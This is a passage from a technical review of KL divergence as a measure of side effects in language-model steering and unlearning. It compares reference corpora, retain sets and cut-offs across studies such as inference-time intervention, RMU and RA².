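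For Alpaca and Vicuna, the rise in loss is only a little over half the KL. This is likely because these models learned to follow instructions and hold conversations, so web pages are less typical of what they would write. Perplexity alone would have made the edits to these models look considerably milder than KL does.

### Comparing truthful and random directions

In the cross-validated results, the truthful direction has a KL of 0.27 and the random direction has a KL of 0.02. The anger vector, in contrast, changed predictions less than a random vector did. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the random vectors were scaled differently in the two comparisons.

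Turner and colleagues gave the anger vector and the random vector the same length. Li and colleagues used α = 20 for both directions but multiplied it by σ, which depends on the direction. If a head's activations vary more along the truthful direction than along a random one, the shift along the truthful direction is longer.

For small shifts, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift's length. If the model were equally sensitive to both directions, a truthful shift 3.7 times as long as the random one would therefore produce the whole difference between 0.02 and 0.27. The table of results gives α but not the lengths, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the difference comes from length and how much from direction.

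Scaling by σ is still a sensible choice because it accounts for how much a head's activation normally varies. It shows the effect of moving the activation 20 standard deviations, while matching lengths tests whether the model is more sensitive to one direction than another. Neither method matches the directions by their effect on the target, which would be impossible for a random direction because it has almost no effect on truthfulness.

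In the random-direction baseline, shifting 48 heads of LLaMA-7B by 20 standard deviations barely changed the model. This suggests that the KL of 0.27 does not come only from disturbing that many heads. The researchers similarly concluded that arbitrary changes to the heads have little effect on the model, while a coordinated change can alter its behaviour.

### Fine-tuning and benchmark scores

The fine-tuned LLaMA-7B gave truthful answers 47.1% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the steered model under the same protocol. Its KL was 0.01, one-fortieth of the steered model's. Taken at face value, these KL values suggest that fine-tuning was by far the more specific edit.

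However, the fine-tuning data included OpenWebText, which was also the source of the test texts. Li and colleagues added it because fine-tuning on the questions alone drastically raised both loss and KL. The low KL shows that the method preserved predictions on OpenWebText, but is weak evidence about other kinds of text, such as conversations or code.

Dividing the combined score by the share of truthful answers gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 97% to 77% after fine-tuning, but only to 89% with the intervention. Much of the fine-tuned model's gain in truthfulness may therefore have come from avoiding the question. This drop is consistent with the low KL because it occurred on the target questions, where a specific edit can change the model's answers. However, the KL and the share of truthful answers alone would not reveal it.

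The intervention also improved LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 35.7% to 40.2%. The researchers reused the directions and settings they had found with TruthfulQA unchanged. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. In both sets, the model got a question right if it gave the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one, usually written by GPT-4.

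The researchers did not report KL for these tests, but the same method had produced values of 0.27 and 0.40 on OpenWebText. A KL of that size is therefore compatible with better exam results, even though the model had become worse at predicting web pages.

MMLU is an imperfect test of side effects here because an intervention that promotes truthful answers might also help with factual questions. The researchers suggest that MMLU scores improved most because the benchmark resembles TruthfulQA. The result shows that a high KL on web text need not mean a loss of knowledge, but the intervention may still have harmed abilities further from the target, such as writing a story or following a long instruction.

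### Truth directions and a cut-off of 0.1

Researchers have more recently used KL to decide which edits to keep. Yu and colleagues looked for directions that control whether a model accepts a simple factual statement. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the model should answer "Yes", and removing the right direction should make it answer "No". They searched for up to five such directions, at right angles to each other, such that any combination with positive weights would also work, and they call the set of these combinations a cone.

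A training procedure found the directions by minimising three quantities together. Two of them measured failures to switch the model's answer, and the third was the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models on 30-token continuations of Alpaca instructions.

For the final test, the researchers chose 200 Alpaca prompts that were unlikely to raise questions of fact, such as requests to summarise or rewrite a text. They removed the directions at every layer and token position, and rejected any cone that contained a direction with a KL above 0.1. The mean values for the remaining cones were:

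| Model | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.045 |

The researchers conclude that the directions are highly specific. Removing a single direction had a strong effect on the target, switching at least 98.6% of answers in each of the five models they tested for this. But the low KL values are not independent evidence of specificity, because the training procedure had minimised KL on the same dataset and the cut-off then removed the cones with the highest values. As with the fine-tuned LLaMA, the test mainly shows that the training did what it was designed to do.

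It is also unclear how strong an effect each KL value corresponds to, because the researchers give one KL per model, while the share of answers switched depended on the number of directions. In Gemma-2-2B, cones with one or two directions switched every answer, while those with five switched only 27%. The larger models had especially low KL values only in the Gemma family, although the researchers state this without that restriction. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a higher KL than the 7-billion-parameter one.

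How strict the cut-off of 0.1 is depends on whether the reported values are totals over a continuation or averages per token. The training formula, as written, compares the probabilities of whole 30-token continuations. If the reported values are also totals, the cut-off allows only about 0.003 nats per token, which is strict. If they are averages per token, it allows 3 nats over the continuation, which is enough in principle to change almost any behaviour.

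### KL per unit of effect

An edit can have a low KL just because it hardly does anything, so some researchers divide KL by the size of the effect. Duan includes such a ratio in a study of steering with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable concept. To steer the model, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations.

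Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, to test whether side effects can be predicted before steering. The two main measures are stability and collateral spread. Stability is high if a feature changes the logits in a similar way across contexts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

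The predictions used properties such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary. A test on new text compared features predicted to be clean with features predicted to be messy. The clean group did better on both measures only in GPT-2 Small. In Llama, it had less collateral spread (0.209 against 0.281) but was not significantly more stable. In Pythia, it was more stable (0.879 against 0.803) but did not have significantly less collateral spread.

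Duan used KL as a secondary measure. The mean KL(unedited || edited) in these groups was about 0.007 nats in Pythia, 0.001 in Gemma and less than 0.0005 in GPT-2 Small. These values are far below those for inference-time intervention, but each edit added only one feature, at a strength of 1 and at a single position. Duan measured changes in logits and later features, not in generated text, so it is unclear whether the steering was strong enough for a user to notice.

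The ratio divides the mean KL by the average length of the change in the logits. This has several drawbacks:

- It still depends on strength. For weak edits, halving the strength quarters KL but only halves the change in the logits, so the ratio halves.
- It can count a change that has no effect. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities as they were, but increases the length of the change and so lowers the ratio.
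- It does not distinguish the intended effect from side effects. Both contribute to the KL and to the change in the logits.

Collateral spread per unit of effect also varied with the strength of the edit. When Duan raised the strength from 0.5 to 1 in GPT-2 Small, this ratio rose from 0.76 to 1.71 for the clean group.

The KL ratio (KL per unit of effect) and collateral spread sometimes gave different results when used to compare clean and messy features. In Pythia, the two groups differed significantly in the KL ratio (p = 0.00003) but not in collateral spread (p = 0.62). In Gemma, they differed significantly in collateral spread (p = 0.002) but not in the KL ratio (p = 0.36). The KL ratio measures changes in the model's output, while collateral spread measures changes in its internal features, so a study that reports only one of them may miss a difference.

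The effect on the target would be a better denominator, but the formula can still change which edit ranks as more efficient. Li and colleagues found that steering LLaMA-7B along the probe's direction raised the combined score by 4.3 points at a KL of 0.06, or 0.014 nats per point. Steering along the direction between the two averages raised it by 11.8 points at a KL of 0.27, or 0.023 nats per point. The probe's direction looks more efficient by this measure. Dividing the square root of KL by the gain, to allow for the faster growth of KL with strength, reverses the order, giving 0.057 for the probe's direction and 0.044 for the other.

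Wang and colleagues compare the methods at equal effect, which avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about how KL grows with the strength of the edit.

### What could justify a cut-off

Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, on directions that control refusal, as precedent for their cut-off of 0.1. Following precedent makes studies easier to compare only if they also use the same texts, positions and order of KL, and it does not establish that edits with a KL below 0.1 are harmless.

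A KL cut-off of 0.1 has no special mathematical meaning. By Pinsker's inequality, it allows changes in probability of up to 22 percentage points. A KL of at most 0.02 keeps changes within 10 points, and a KL of at most 0.005 keeps them within 5. A cut-off derived this way has a clear justification, but it applies only to the next token and may reject many edits that merely change the wording.

Another option is to compare an edit with changes that people already accept. A KL close to the value for two number formats of the same model would be hard to distinguish from rounding error. A random shift gives a higher baseline of 0.02 for LLaMA-7B. These comparisons show whether a KL is unusually large for that model and corpus, but even a change as small as rounding error can include a rare, serious failure, as the calculation for one prompt in 1,000 showed.

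Researchers have also judged similar numbers very differently. Li and colleagues described the increases in loss and KL for Alpaca and Vicuna as "relatively low", although the KL values were 0.61 and 1.41. A cut-off of 0.1 on OpenWebText would have ruled out both of these edits and the main intervention on LLaMA-7B. It would have accepted the fine-tuned model, whose answers were much less informative, and the random direction, which had almost no effect.

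Weakening the LLaMA intervention would also bring it below the cut-off. If the square rule held over the whole range, reducing α from 20 to about 12 would be enough, but the edit would then improve the model's truthfulness less.

A KL cut-off is easier to defend as a rule for comparing methods than as a safety standard. Researchers can tune every method to stay below the same KL on the same corpus and see which affects the target most. Any reasonable cut-off will do, but the ranking of methods may depend on it, so several are worth trying.

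To set a KL cut-off that shows an edit is safe, researchers would have to apply many edits to a model, measure both KL and the side effects that concern them, and find a KL value below which those side effects are rare. They would then have to check that the cut-off also holds for other kinds of edit, since fine-tuning and steering made LLaMA-7B about equally truthful with KL values that differed by a factor of 40.

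## Which texts count as unrelated

KL divergence measures an edit's effects only on the texts tested, so the choice of reference corpus determines which side effects a test can detect. Researchers can use text far from the target to check for general damage to the model, and text close to it to check how precise the edit is. In several unlearning experiments, models kept almost all of their accuracy on distant questions but lost much of it on harmless questions near the target.

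### Common reference texts

Researchers mostly use four kinds of text, and each rests on an assumption about where side effects would appear.

| Reference text | Example | Assumption | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | OpenWebText | Damage will appear across ordinary writing | Changes in conversation or on rare topics |
| Encyclopedia articles | WikiText | Factual prose represents the model's knowledge and command of language | Changes in informal text, dialogue or code |
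| Harmless instructions | Alpaca | Most users make requests like these | Changes on topics and formats outside the set |
| Text near the target | Questions about a forgotten author's contemporaries | A precise edit leaves close neighbours alone | Damage to distant topics |

Web pages and encyclopedia articles are free and plentiful, and many studies use them, which makes results easier to compare. But a random sample of web pages will include some text related to almost any common target. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small chat models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, by changing sparse autoencoder features. One feature responds to text about evolution and natural selection. Its activation reached 10.88 on a dataset about hazardous biology and 2.6 on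 the same amount of OpenWebText, in passages about adaptation and survival. Changing this feature will alter some predictions on ordinary web pages, which is a side effect unless the target includes evolution in general.

### How researchers decide what is unrelated

For activation addition's wedding vector, Turner and colleagues counted a document as related if it contained any of nine wedding-related words. Anyone can reproduce this rule, and counting the words gives a rough measure of how related a document is. But the rule misses a page about choosing an engagement ring if the page uses none of the nine words, and it counts a politician's biography as related for a single mention of a wedding.

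Other researchers rely on their own judgement. Yao and colleagues accept any prompt from a different domain, so if the forget set contains harmful questions, any harmless prompt will do. Farrell and colleagues tested for side effects with four MMLU subjects that they considered unrelated to biology: US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Human ageing is a questionable choice, since it is partly biological.

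Links between Wikipedia pages are a more systematic way to find text near a target. To make a model unlearn a person, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-Out*, select ten people whose pages link to and from the target's page, favouring those with the most page views. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, object that requiring links in both directions leaves out obvious neighbours. For example, the page for the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi links to Florence, where he was born, but the page for Florence does not link back.

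Bushipaka and colleagues distinguish three kinds of neighbour. A direct neighbour of the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi is something connected to him, such as Florence. An indirect neighbour shares his field or period, as other Italian historians do. A syntactic neighbour is a question with the same form. "When was Donald Trump born?" is a syntactic neighbour of "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", although the two men have no connection.

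Researchers can also use the model itself to separate related from unrelated text. Farrell and colleagues discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of WikiText, then ranked the rest by how often they were active on text about hazardous biology. This in effect defines "unrelated" as "like WikiText". It also guarantees that the edit will rarely act on such text, regardless of how it affects other text.

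### Web text and chat models

Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations, in which special markers separate the user's message from the reply. Raw web pages lack these markers and contain few direct requests. Refusals occur mostly in replies, so an edit could change how often a chat model refuses while barely affecting its predictions on a news article. Web pages are also less typical of what a chat model would write, as the results for Alpaca and Vicuna suggested.

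A KL test can also miss damage when the unrelated text differs in format from the forget set. Yao and colleagues report that if the forget set and the normal data have very different formats, a model can learn to choose its response by format alone. For example, if the forget set is harmful questions and the normal data is passages from books, the model could learn to produce nonsense after any question, harmful or not, and continue books as before. A KL test on books would then give a value close to zero even though the model can no longer answer questions.

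They solved this by matching the formats. To unlearn answers to harmful questions, they used TruthfulQA questions as normal data, and to unlearn the text of a Harry Potter novel, they used passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books. At least some of a reference corpus should likewise have the format of the target.

Farrell and colleagues found that web text and exam questions can rank two methods in opposite orders. They compared their sparse autoencoder edits of gemma-2-2b-it with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), an established method that changes the model's weights. They used two measures of side effects:

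- the increase in loss over 50,000 tokens of OpenWebText
- accuracy on 300 questions from the four MMLU subjects, all of which the original model had answered correctly in every possible order of the four options

At similar levels of unlearning, the autoencoder edits increased the loss on web text less than RMU did, but they caused more errors on the MMLU questions. This may be because the researchers chose features that are rare in WikiText, and a feature can be rare in encyclopedia articles but common in exam questions. The comparison used loss, so increases and decreases on web text may have cancelled out, and KL might have ranked the methods differently. Still, a researcher who tested only on web text would have preferred the method that did more harm on unrelated questions.

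Web text can still help choose how strong an edit should be. In gemma-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues set the evolution feature to increasingly negative values whenever it was active. By about −20, the model had switched from the correct answer to a wrong one on one biology question, giving the wrong answer a probability above 99%, while its loss on web text had hardly risen. More negative values left the answer unchanged but increased the added loss by several orders of magnitude, although it remained small in absolute terms.

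### KL as a training penalty

In unlearning, researchers use KL both to test a model and to train it. Yao and colleagues train the model to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

L = ε₁L_forget + ε₂L_random + ε₃L_normal

L_forget is the negative of the loss on unwanted responses, so minimising it amounts to gradient ascent. L_random is the loss on random responses to the same prompts, taken from the normal data, and it trains the model to answer harmful prompts with irrelevant text. L_normal is the KL penalty:

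L_normal = Σ Σ KL(P_original(· | x, y_<i) || P_current(· | x, y_<i))

The outer sum runs over pairs of a normal prompt x and a response y. The inner sum runs over the tokens of y, where y_<i is the tokens before position i. The weights ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set the balance between forgetting and preservation.

The penalty has no effect at the start of training, because the two models are identical and both the KL and its slope are zero. KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the penalty limits small drifts weakly and larger ones more strongly. It therefore allows some drift on normal text, and the amount depends on ε₃.

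Other methods preserve activations instead of predictions. RMU, as Farrell and colleagues describe it, changes weights in three layers. One part of its training objective alters the model's activations on hazardous text, and another keeps its activations on WikiText close to the original ones. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also preserves activations on WikiText, by penalising their squared difference from the original activations at one chosen layer. It moves activations on hazardous text towards nearby activations from the retain set, while RMU moves them away from their original values but not specifically towards retain-set activations.

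If the activations at some layer are identical at every position and the later layers have not changed, the predictions must be identical too. Preserving activations is therefore stricter than a KL penalty, which allows any internal change that does not change the predictions. Both have the weakness that they apply only to the texts used in training.

Farrell and colleagues use no penalty in their autoencoder edits. They choose the features and the strength of the edit, then measure how much the loss rises.

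### Testing on the penalised corpus

A low KL on a corpus is weak evidence that an edit is specific if training minimised KL on that same corpus. The fine-tuned LLaMA-7B's KL of 0.01 had a similar problem.

When Yao and colleagues trained a model to unlearn harmful answers, they used TruthfulQA both for the penalty and as the source of their normal test prompts. In the Harry Potter experiment, they used BookCorpus for both. Testing on new passages from the same source would be less circular, because it would show that the model had not merely memorised how to respond to the training passages. But it would not show that the model's predictions on other kinds of text had been preserved.

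The preserved set can be narrow, as in Yao and colleagues' experiment on false answers. The forget set came from HaluEval, whose questions they call intentionally misleading. The preserved set came from TruthfulQA, whose questions they call straightforward, though its creators wrote them to invite misconceptions. Yao and colleagues note that the model can use the difference between the datasets to select which questions to answer. A low KL on TruthfulQA could therefore mean only that the model recognises questions in that style.

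The test is only partly circular because a model can still fail it. After Yao and colleagues unlearned harmful answers in Llama 2 7B, they compared its answers to TruthfulQA questions with the original model's, using an automatic similarity score where higher means closer. Two sets of answers from the original model scored −0.421 against each other, because its answers vary between samples. The unlearned model scored −0.689, or −1.319 when training included the random responses, a noticeable change even though the KL penalty used questions from the same dataset. A bad result on a penalised corpus is therefore strong evidence of side effects, though a good result is only weak evidence that there are none.

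A better test uses a corpus from another source, which the researchers set aside until they have fixed the edit's strength and the weight of the penalty. If they use the corpus to choose between versions of an edit, the chosen version will have a low KL on it partly because they selected for that. This happened when Yu and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.1.

### A retrained model as the standard

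Specificity tests usually compare the edited model with the unedited one, which may be the wrong standard for unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the aim of unlearning as approximating a model retrained without the forget set. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) define the ideal result as a model trained only on the retain set. Such a model would differ from the original on some questions outside the forget set.

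Suppose a user asks for the name of a Florentine historian. The original model gives "Varchi" a probability of 0.3. A model that has never read about him gives his name 0.01, with the other names sharing the remainder in the same proportions as before. The KL divergence from the original model to the retrained one is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.01) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.99) = 0.78 nats.

For this question, a perfectly unlearned model has a KL of 0.78 from the original, and a model with a KL of zero has not forgotten Varchi.

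Retraining a large model is extremely expensive. Yao and colleagues therefore assume that unlearning should not affect answers to normal prompts and use the original model as their standard there. The MUSE benchmark, which tests the removal of books and news articles, allows a partial check of this assumption because it includes retrained models. Ling and colleagues give these scores for questions about the forgotten and retained material:

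| Model | Books, forgotten | Books, retained | News, forgotten | News, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4 | 66.9 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 29.2 | 69.1 | 32.3 | 54.4 |

The original and retrained models score within about 2 points of each other on retained material, so the original is a reasonable substitute for the retrained model by this measure. On forgotten material, the retrained model still gets about half the original's score, presumably because it can guess some answers or learned them elsewhere. An unlearning method that reduces this score to zero goes further than retraining would. Plain gradient ascent did so in both tests, and it also reduced the score on retained material to zero.

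Two models can get similar scores on a set of questions while making different predictions. Retraining also introduces random differences, for example from the order of the training texts, so even two models retrained on the same data would have a KL above zero. Anyone who measures KL from a retrained model needs the KL between two such models as a baseline.

Ling and colleagues also used two models from the Deep Ignorance project, one trained with dual-use biology texts and one without. On 3,000 harmless questions placed after a hazardous one, their own unlearned model gave the answers closest to those of the pair. However, they compared the answers on a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional picture that can distort the distances between groups. KL values for the same questions would have been more direct evidence.

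Without a retrained model, researchers have to guess how one would behave. Xu and colleagues asked the original model about invented facts, which it could not have learned. Its predictions were more spread out than for facts it had memorised, so they trained the model to be similarly uncertain about the facts it was meant to forget. They also rewarded it for refusing to answer, although a retrained model might not refuse a question about something it had never read.

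The right standard depends on the purpose of the edit. If someone has asked a developer to delete their data, the natural ideal is a model that never saw the data. Yao and colleagues reject that ideal for harmful answers because they want the model to stop giving such answers whether or not particular training texts caused them. Steering usually removes no training data, so there is no retrained model to compare with, and the unedited model is the only practical standard.

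### Text from inside and outside the target's domain

Experiments that compare near and distant texts mostly vary the retain set, and they measure accuracy or overlap between answers instead of KL. Their results still show where side effects occur, and therefore which texts a KL test should include.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIL*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on private and copyrighted material until it reproduced all of it, then made it unlearn part of each. The model had to forget some private facts, such as phone numbers, but keep non-sensitive facts about the same kind of people. As baselines, they combined gradient ascent on the forget set with either ordinary training (gradient descent) or a KL penalty to preserve the rest. They tried each method with data from the same domains as the forget set (in-distribution) and with data from other domains.

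| Method of preservation | Private facts retained (%) | Copyright material retained (%) | General tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 100 | 43.8 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 26.3 |
| Ordinary training, in-distribution | 59.6 | 77.7 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary training, outside | 2.4 | 3.3 | 39.7 |
| KL penalty, in-distribution | 0.9 | 76.7 | 34.2 |
| KL penalty, outside | 0.3 | 0.6 | 38.8 |

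(A dash precedes each of the last four variants in the paper's own table. It marks an item in a list and does not mean that the researchers removed the data.)

All of these variants removed at least 96% of the material they were meant to remove. Data from outside the domains preserved general abilities better, but the model retained at most 3.3% of the neighbouring material it should have kept within them. Someone who looked only at general tasks would therefore have chosen the outside data. Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat showed the same pattern, retaining none of the neighbouring material with outside data.

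The KL penalty was not reliable even on in-distribution data, since the model kept only 0.9% of the private facts it should have kept. On the retained copyright material, the model was right 76.7% of the time, but its perplexity rose from 1.00 to about 100 million. The original model had been almost certain of every token, so such a high perplexity implies a large KL. A KL test on this material would have detected the damage, even though training had penalised KL on the same kind of data.

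Kim and colleagues do not describe a separate test set for the retained material, so the high scores for in-distribution data may come partly from testing the model on examples it was trained on.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, found a much smaller difference. They made Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn eight famous people and compared two retain sets: Wikipedia text, and questions about people and things related to the target. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer:

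| Preservation method and retain set | Forgotten people | Their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| Ordinary training, Wikipedia | 0.483 | 0.564 |
| Ordinary training, neighbours | 0.486 | 0.584 |
| KL penalty, Wikipedia | 0.535 | 0.603 |
| KL penalty, neighbours | 0.541 | 0.616 |

Using neighbours instead of Wikipedia prevented about 15% of the damage to neighbouring knowledge with either method, but made forgetting very slightly weaker. Chance could explain differences this small, and the paper gives no error margins for this comparison.

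The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. Kim and colleagues removed almost all of the target material, while Li, Zhang and colleagues removed less than a third of the target knowledge by their measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested neighbouring knowledge with questions from an existing benchmark, which makes their test less circular. Near text probably matters more when unlearning is stronger, but neither study tested this directly.

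### Which neighbours to include

Bushipaka and colleagues compared retain sets built from different kinds of neighbour. They made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct forget 20 little-known people and tested it on 738 questions covering direct neighbours, indirect neighbours and general knowledge. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.73 on these questions.

One method, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. When the retain set included direct neighbours, the model forgot the targets very well. But its score on related questions fell below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 people, while its accuracy on MMLU, the distant test, rose by about 1.3%.

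The retain set with indirect neighbours preserved the mixed test score better than the one with direct neighbours, but its size may explain the result. It had 1,437 questions, including general knowledge, compared with 657. Bushipaka and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of neighbour, but their balanced set did not consistently beat the others. For a KL test, it matters more that scores on MMLU and the neighbouring questions moved in opposite directions.

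### Harmless questions in a hazardous context

Ling and colleagues made Zephyr-7B-β forget hazardous knowledge from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, using WikiText as the retain set. They then tested it on ordinary MMLU questions and on two versions closer to the forgotten material: one with hazard-related content inserted into the questions, and one with a WMDP example placed before each question. Each question had the same harmless correct answer in all three versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs. Guessing would give 25%.

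| Model | Hazardous biology | Ordinary MMLU | MMLU with inserted content | MMLU after a WMDP example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

All three methods reduced scores on ordinary MMLU by less than 2 points. But when a WMDP example came before the question, RMU's score fell by 26 points, RA²'s fell by 14, and the score of RMU's adversarial version fell to the level of guessing. In one example, the RMU model gave the correct answer that chlorophyll makes plants green, but it produced "This is a saaaa" when a preface about a biosafety review came before the question.

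The researchers then reversed the direction in which RA² moves activations on hazardous text and kept everything else the same. Scores on hazardous knowledge and ordinary MMLU changed by a point or less, but accuracy after a WMDP example fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Testing only on distant questions would have missed this large difference between the two versions near the target. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, distant questions did show some of the damage, as RMU reduced ordinary MMLU from 72.9% to 57.3%.

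Ling and colleagues measured how far the logits for the four answer options moved from the original model's, rather than KL. They asked the same questions after a harmful-looking cue and after a harmless one. The harmful-looking cue added 1.44 to the movement for RMU but only 0.07 for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent looks better by this measure because it had badly damaged the model in both cases, leaving its accuracy on ordinary MMLU at 27%. A difference between near and distant text is therefore informative only alongside the two separate values.

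In another test of RA² on Zephyr, using much less retain text barely changed ordinary MMLU accuracy. The researchers cut the retain set from 500 WikiText examples to 25, repeating the examples so that training took just as long, and accuracy went from 56.6% to 56.0%. Accuracy after a WMDP example rose from 41.8% to 51.8%. Weaker forgetting could account for this increase, but the researchers do not say how much hazardous knowledge remained in these runs.

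A retain set of only 25 passages can evidently protect general abilities. A KL test on those passages would be almost entirely circular, but this experiment suggests that it would not necessarily be misleading about other distant text. It would be much less informative about questions near the target.

### Similarity that people may not notice

Researchers usually choose neighbours by topic, but the model may represent texts as similar for other reasons. Xu and colleagues measured how close each retained example was to the forget set in the model's activations. The closest examples kept the least of their original answers after unlearning. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* that unlearning can affect retained examples that resemble the forget set in meaning or share features with it.

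Xu and colleagues applied this finding by sampling the closest retained examples more often during training. In tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct, scores on neighbouring questions rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. Scores on the forgotten facts changed by half a point or less. These results support the idea that distance in the activations identifies examples at risk, and that some of the damage to them can be avoided.

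The distances changed by an average of 1.1% during training, and the ranking of examples stayed nearly the same. Researchers could therefore use the unedited model to rank the texts in a reference corpus and divide them into near and distant groups before making an edit. Xu and colleagues studied unlearning, so it remains to be shown that the same ranking predicts the side effects of steering.

Their results also include negative preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model away from unwanted answers. It reduced the score on neighbouring questions from 87.6 to 72.1, but the MMLU score only from 63.3 to 62.8. Adding a KL penalty on the retain set raised the neighbouring score to 73.7 and weakened forgetting by 2.8 points. With gradient ascent, the same kind of penalty lowered the neighbouring score from 79.8 to 75.5. Including KL in the training objective therefore does not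 ensure that nearby knowledge survives.

Texts can also resemble the target only in form. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) made models forget specific people or things and compared the effects on several kinds of retained question. Performance fell most on questions with the same syntax as the forget set. When they trained the model to retain such questions, performance on them fell less, and results on other kinds were as good or better. They conclude that syntax may matter more than a shared domain or a relationship between the subjects.

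Training a model on harmless data can bring back content it had forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that data with syntax similar to the forgotten content did this even without any overlap in topic. The paper attributes this to similar internal representations and similar effects on the weights.

Syntax is a particular problem for tests that use raw prose. If the forget set consists of short questions about people's lives, a page about railway engineering differs from it in both topic and form, while "When was Donald Trump born?" differs only in topic. A KL test that leaves out such questions omits the kind of text on which Chang and Lee found the most damage. Word lists and Wikipedia links cannot identify these questions because both methods are based only on subject.

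### When a change on nearby text is intended

A precise edit can still produce a high KL on near text. After an edit removes a model's knowledge of Varchi, the model's answer to a question about Florentine historians should change, as the earlier calculation showed, but its answer to a question about the river that flows through Florence should not. Both questions are near the target, so averaging their KL would combine the intended change with any unintended change.

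Ling and colleagues offer a usable rule for separating such cases. An answer is harmless if it neither conveys the knowledge the model should forget nor helps someone infer or find it. Adding context to a question is acceptable if the question stays the same and its answer stays harmless. By this rule, the model should give the same answer to a question about chlorophyll after a passage about biosecurity. The model's predictions within the passage may have to change, so a KL test should score the answer separately.

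The boundary is less clear for steering. An edit that makes a model more truthful should change its predictions wherever a web page repeats a popular myth, so even OpenWebText contains passages where the predictions should change. Steering may also shift behaviours related to the target. Researchers should decide which of these shifts to accept before they see the results, because it is easy to call an unexpected change intended afterwards.

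The right corpus depends on what a researcher wants to claim. A researcher who wants to show that an edit has not damaged a chat model in general can use distant text, if it includes conversations and instructions as well as prose. To show that the edit is specific, the researcher also needs harmless text that is close to the target in topic, form and the activations it produces in the model. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, Bushipaka and colleagues, and Ling and colleagues, good results on distant tests did not reliably predict the effects near the target.

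Near and distant texts also need separate averages. If 1% of the tokens in a corpus come from near text with a mean KL of 0.5 nats, and the rest have a mean of 0.002, the overall mean is 0.007. That is well below the cut-off of 0.1, even though the edit has greatly changed the model's predictions on the near text.

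## What an average over tokens conceals

An edit that changes every prediction slightly can have the same mean per-token KL as one that changes a few predictions drastically. The difference matters because a model generates text one token at a time, so a change to a single early token can lead to a completely different response.

### Two edits with the same mean

Suppose a researcher tests two edits at 1,000 positions. One edit produces a KL of 0.021 nats at every position. The other produces 0.001 nats at 990 positions and 2 nats at the other 10, so its average is also 0.021 nats.

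| Measure | Even edit | Concentrated edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Median KL | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Maximum KL | 0.021 | 2 |
| Share of total KL from the 10 highest positions | 1% | 95% |
| Limit on the average total variation distance | 0.102 | 0.031 |

The concentrated edit looks milder by the last measure because the upper bound on total variation distance grows with the square root of KL. But at its 10 high-KL positions the distance could be as large as 0.93, so the edited model might produce almost entirely different tokens there. Under the even edit, no probability at any position can change by more than about 10 percentage points.

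Whether the concentrated edit is worse depends on what its 10 positions affect. The tokens there could determine only the style of a bullet point, or whether the model answers a dangerous question.

Edits to real models also affect some tokens much more than others. Turner and colleagues tested their wedding vector on 500 web documents, about 500,000 tokens, and recorded how the log-probability of each actual next token changed. They averaged the changes for each distinct token that occurred more than 20 times. Most of these averages roughly followed a normal distribution, but the tails were heavy, especially the upper one. The log-probability of "bride" rose by 1.62 nats on average, a fivefold increase in probability. "Image" had the largest average fall, losing about 30% of its probability.

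These are changes in log-probability, not KL values, and the rise for "bride" was intended. They still show how little a large change to a rare word adds to an average. If "bride" came next 50 times in the 500,000 tokens, its fivefold increase in probability would change the overall mean by only 0.00016 nats. An unintended change of the same size to an equally rare word would be just as hard to detect.

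### How early tokens redirect a response

A chat model that has written "Sorry, I can't" will probably go on to refuse, and one that has written "Sure, here is" will probably go on to answer. An edit can therefore change whether the model refuses by changing only the first few words of its response.

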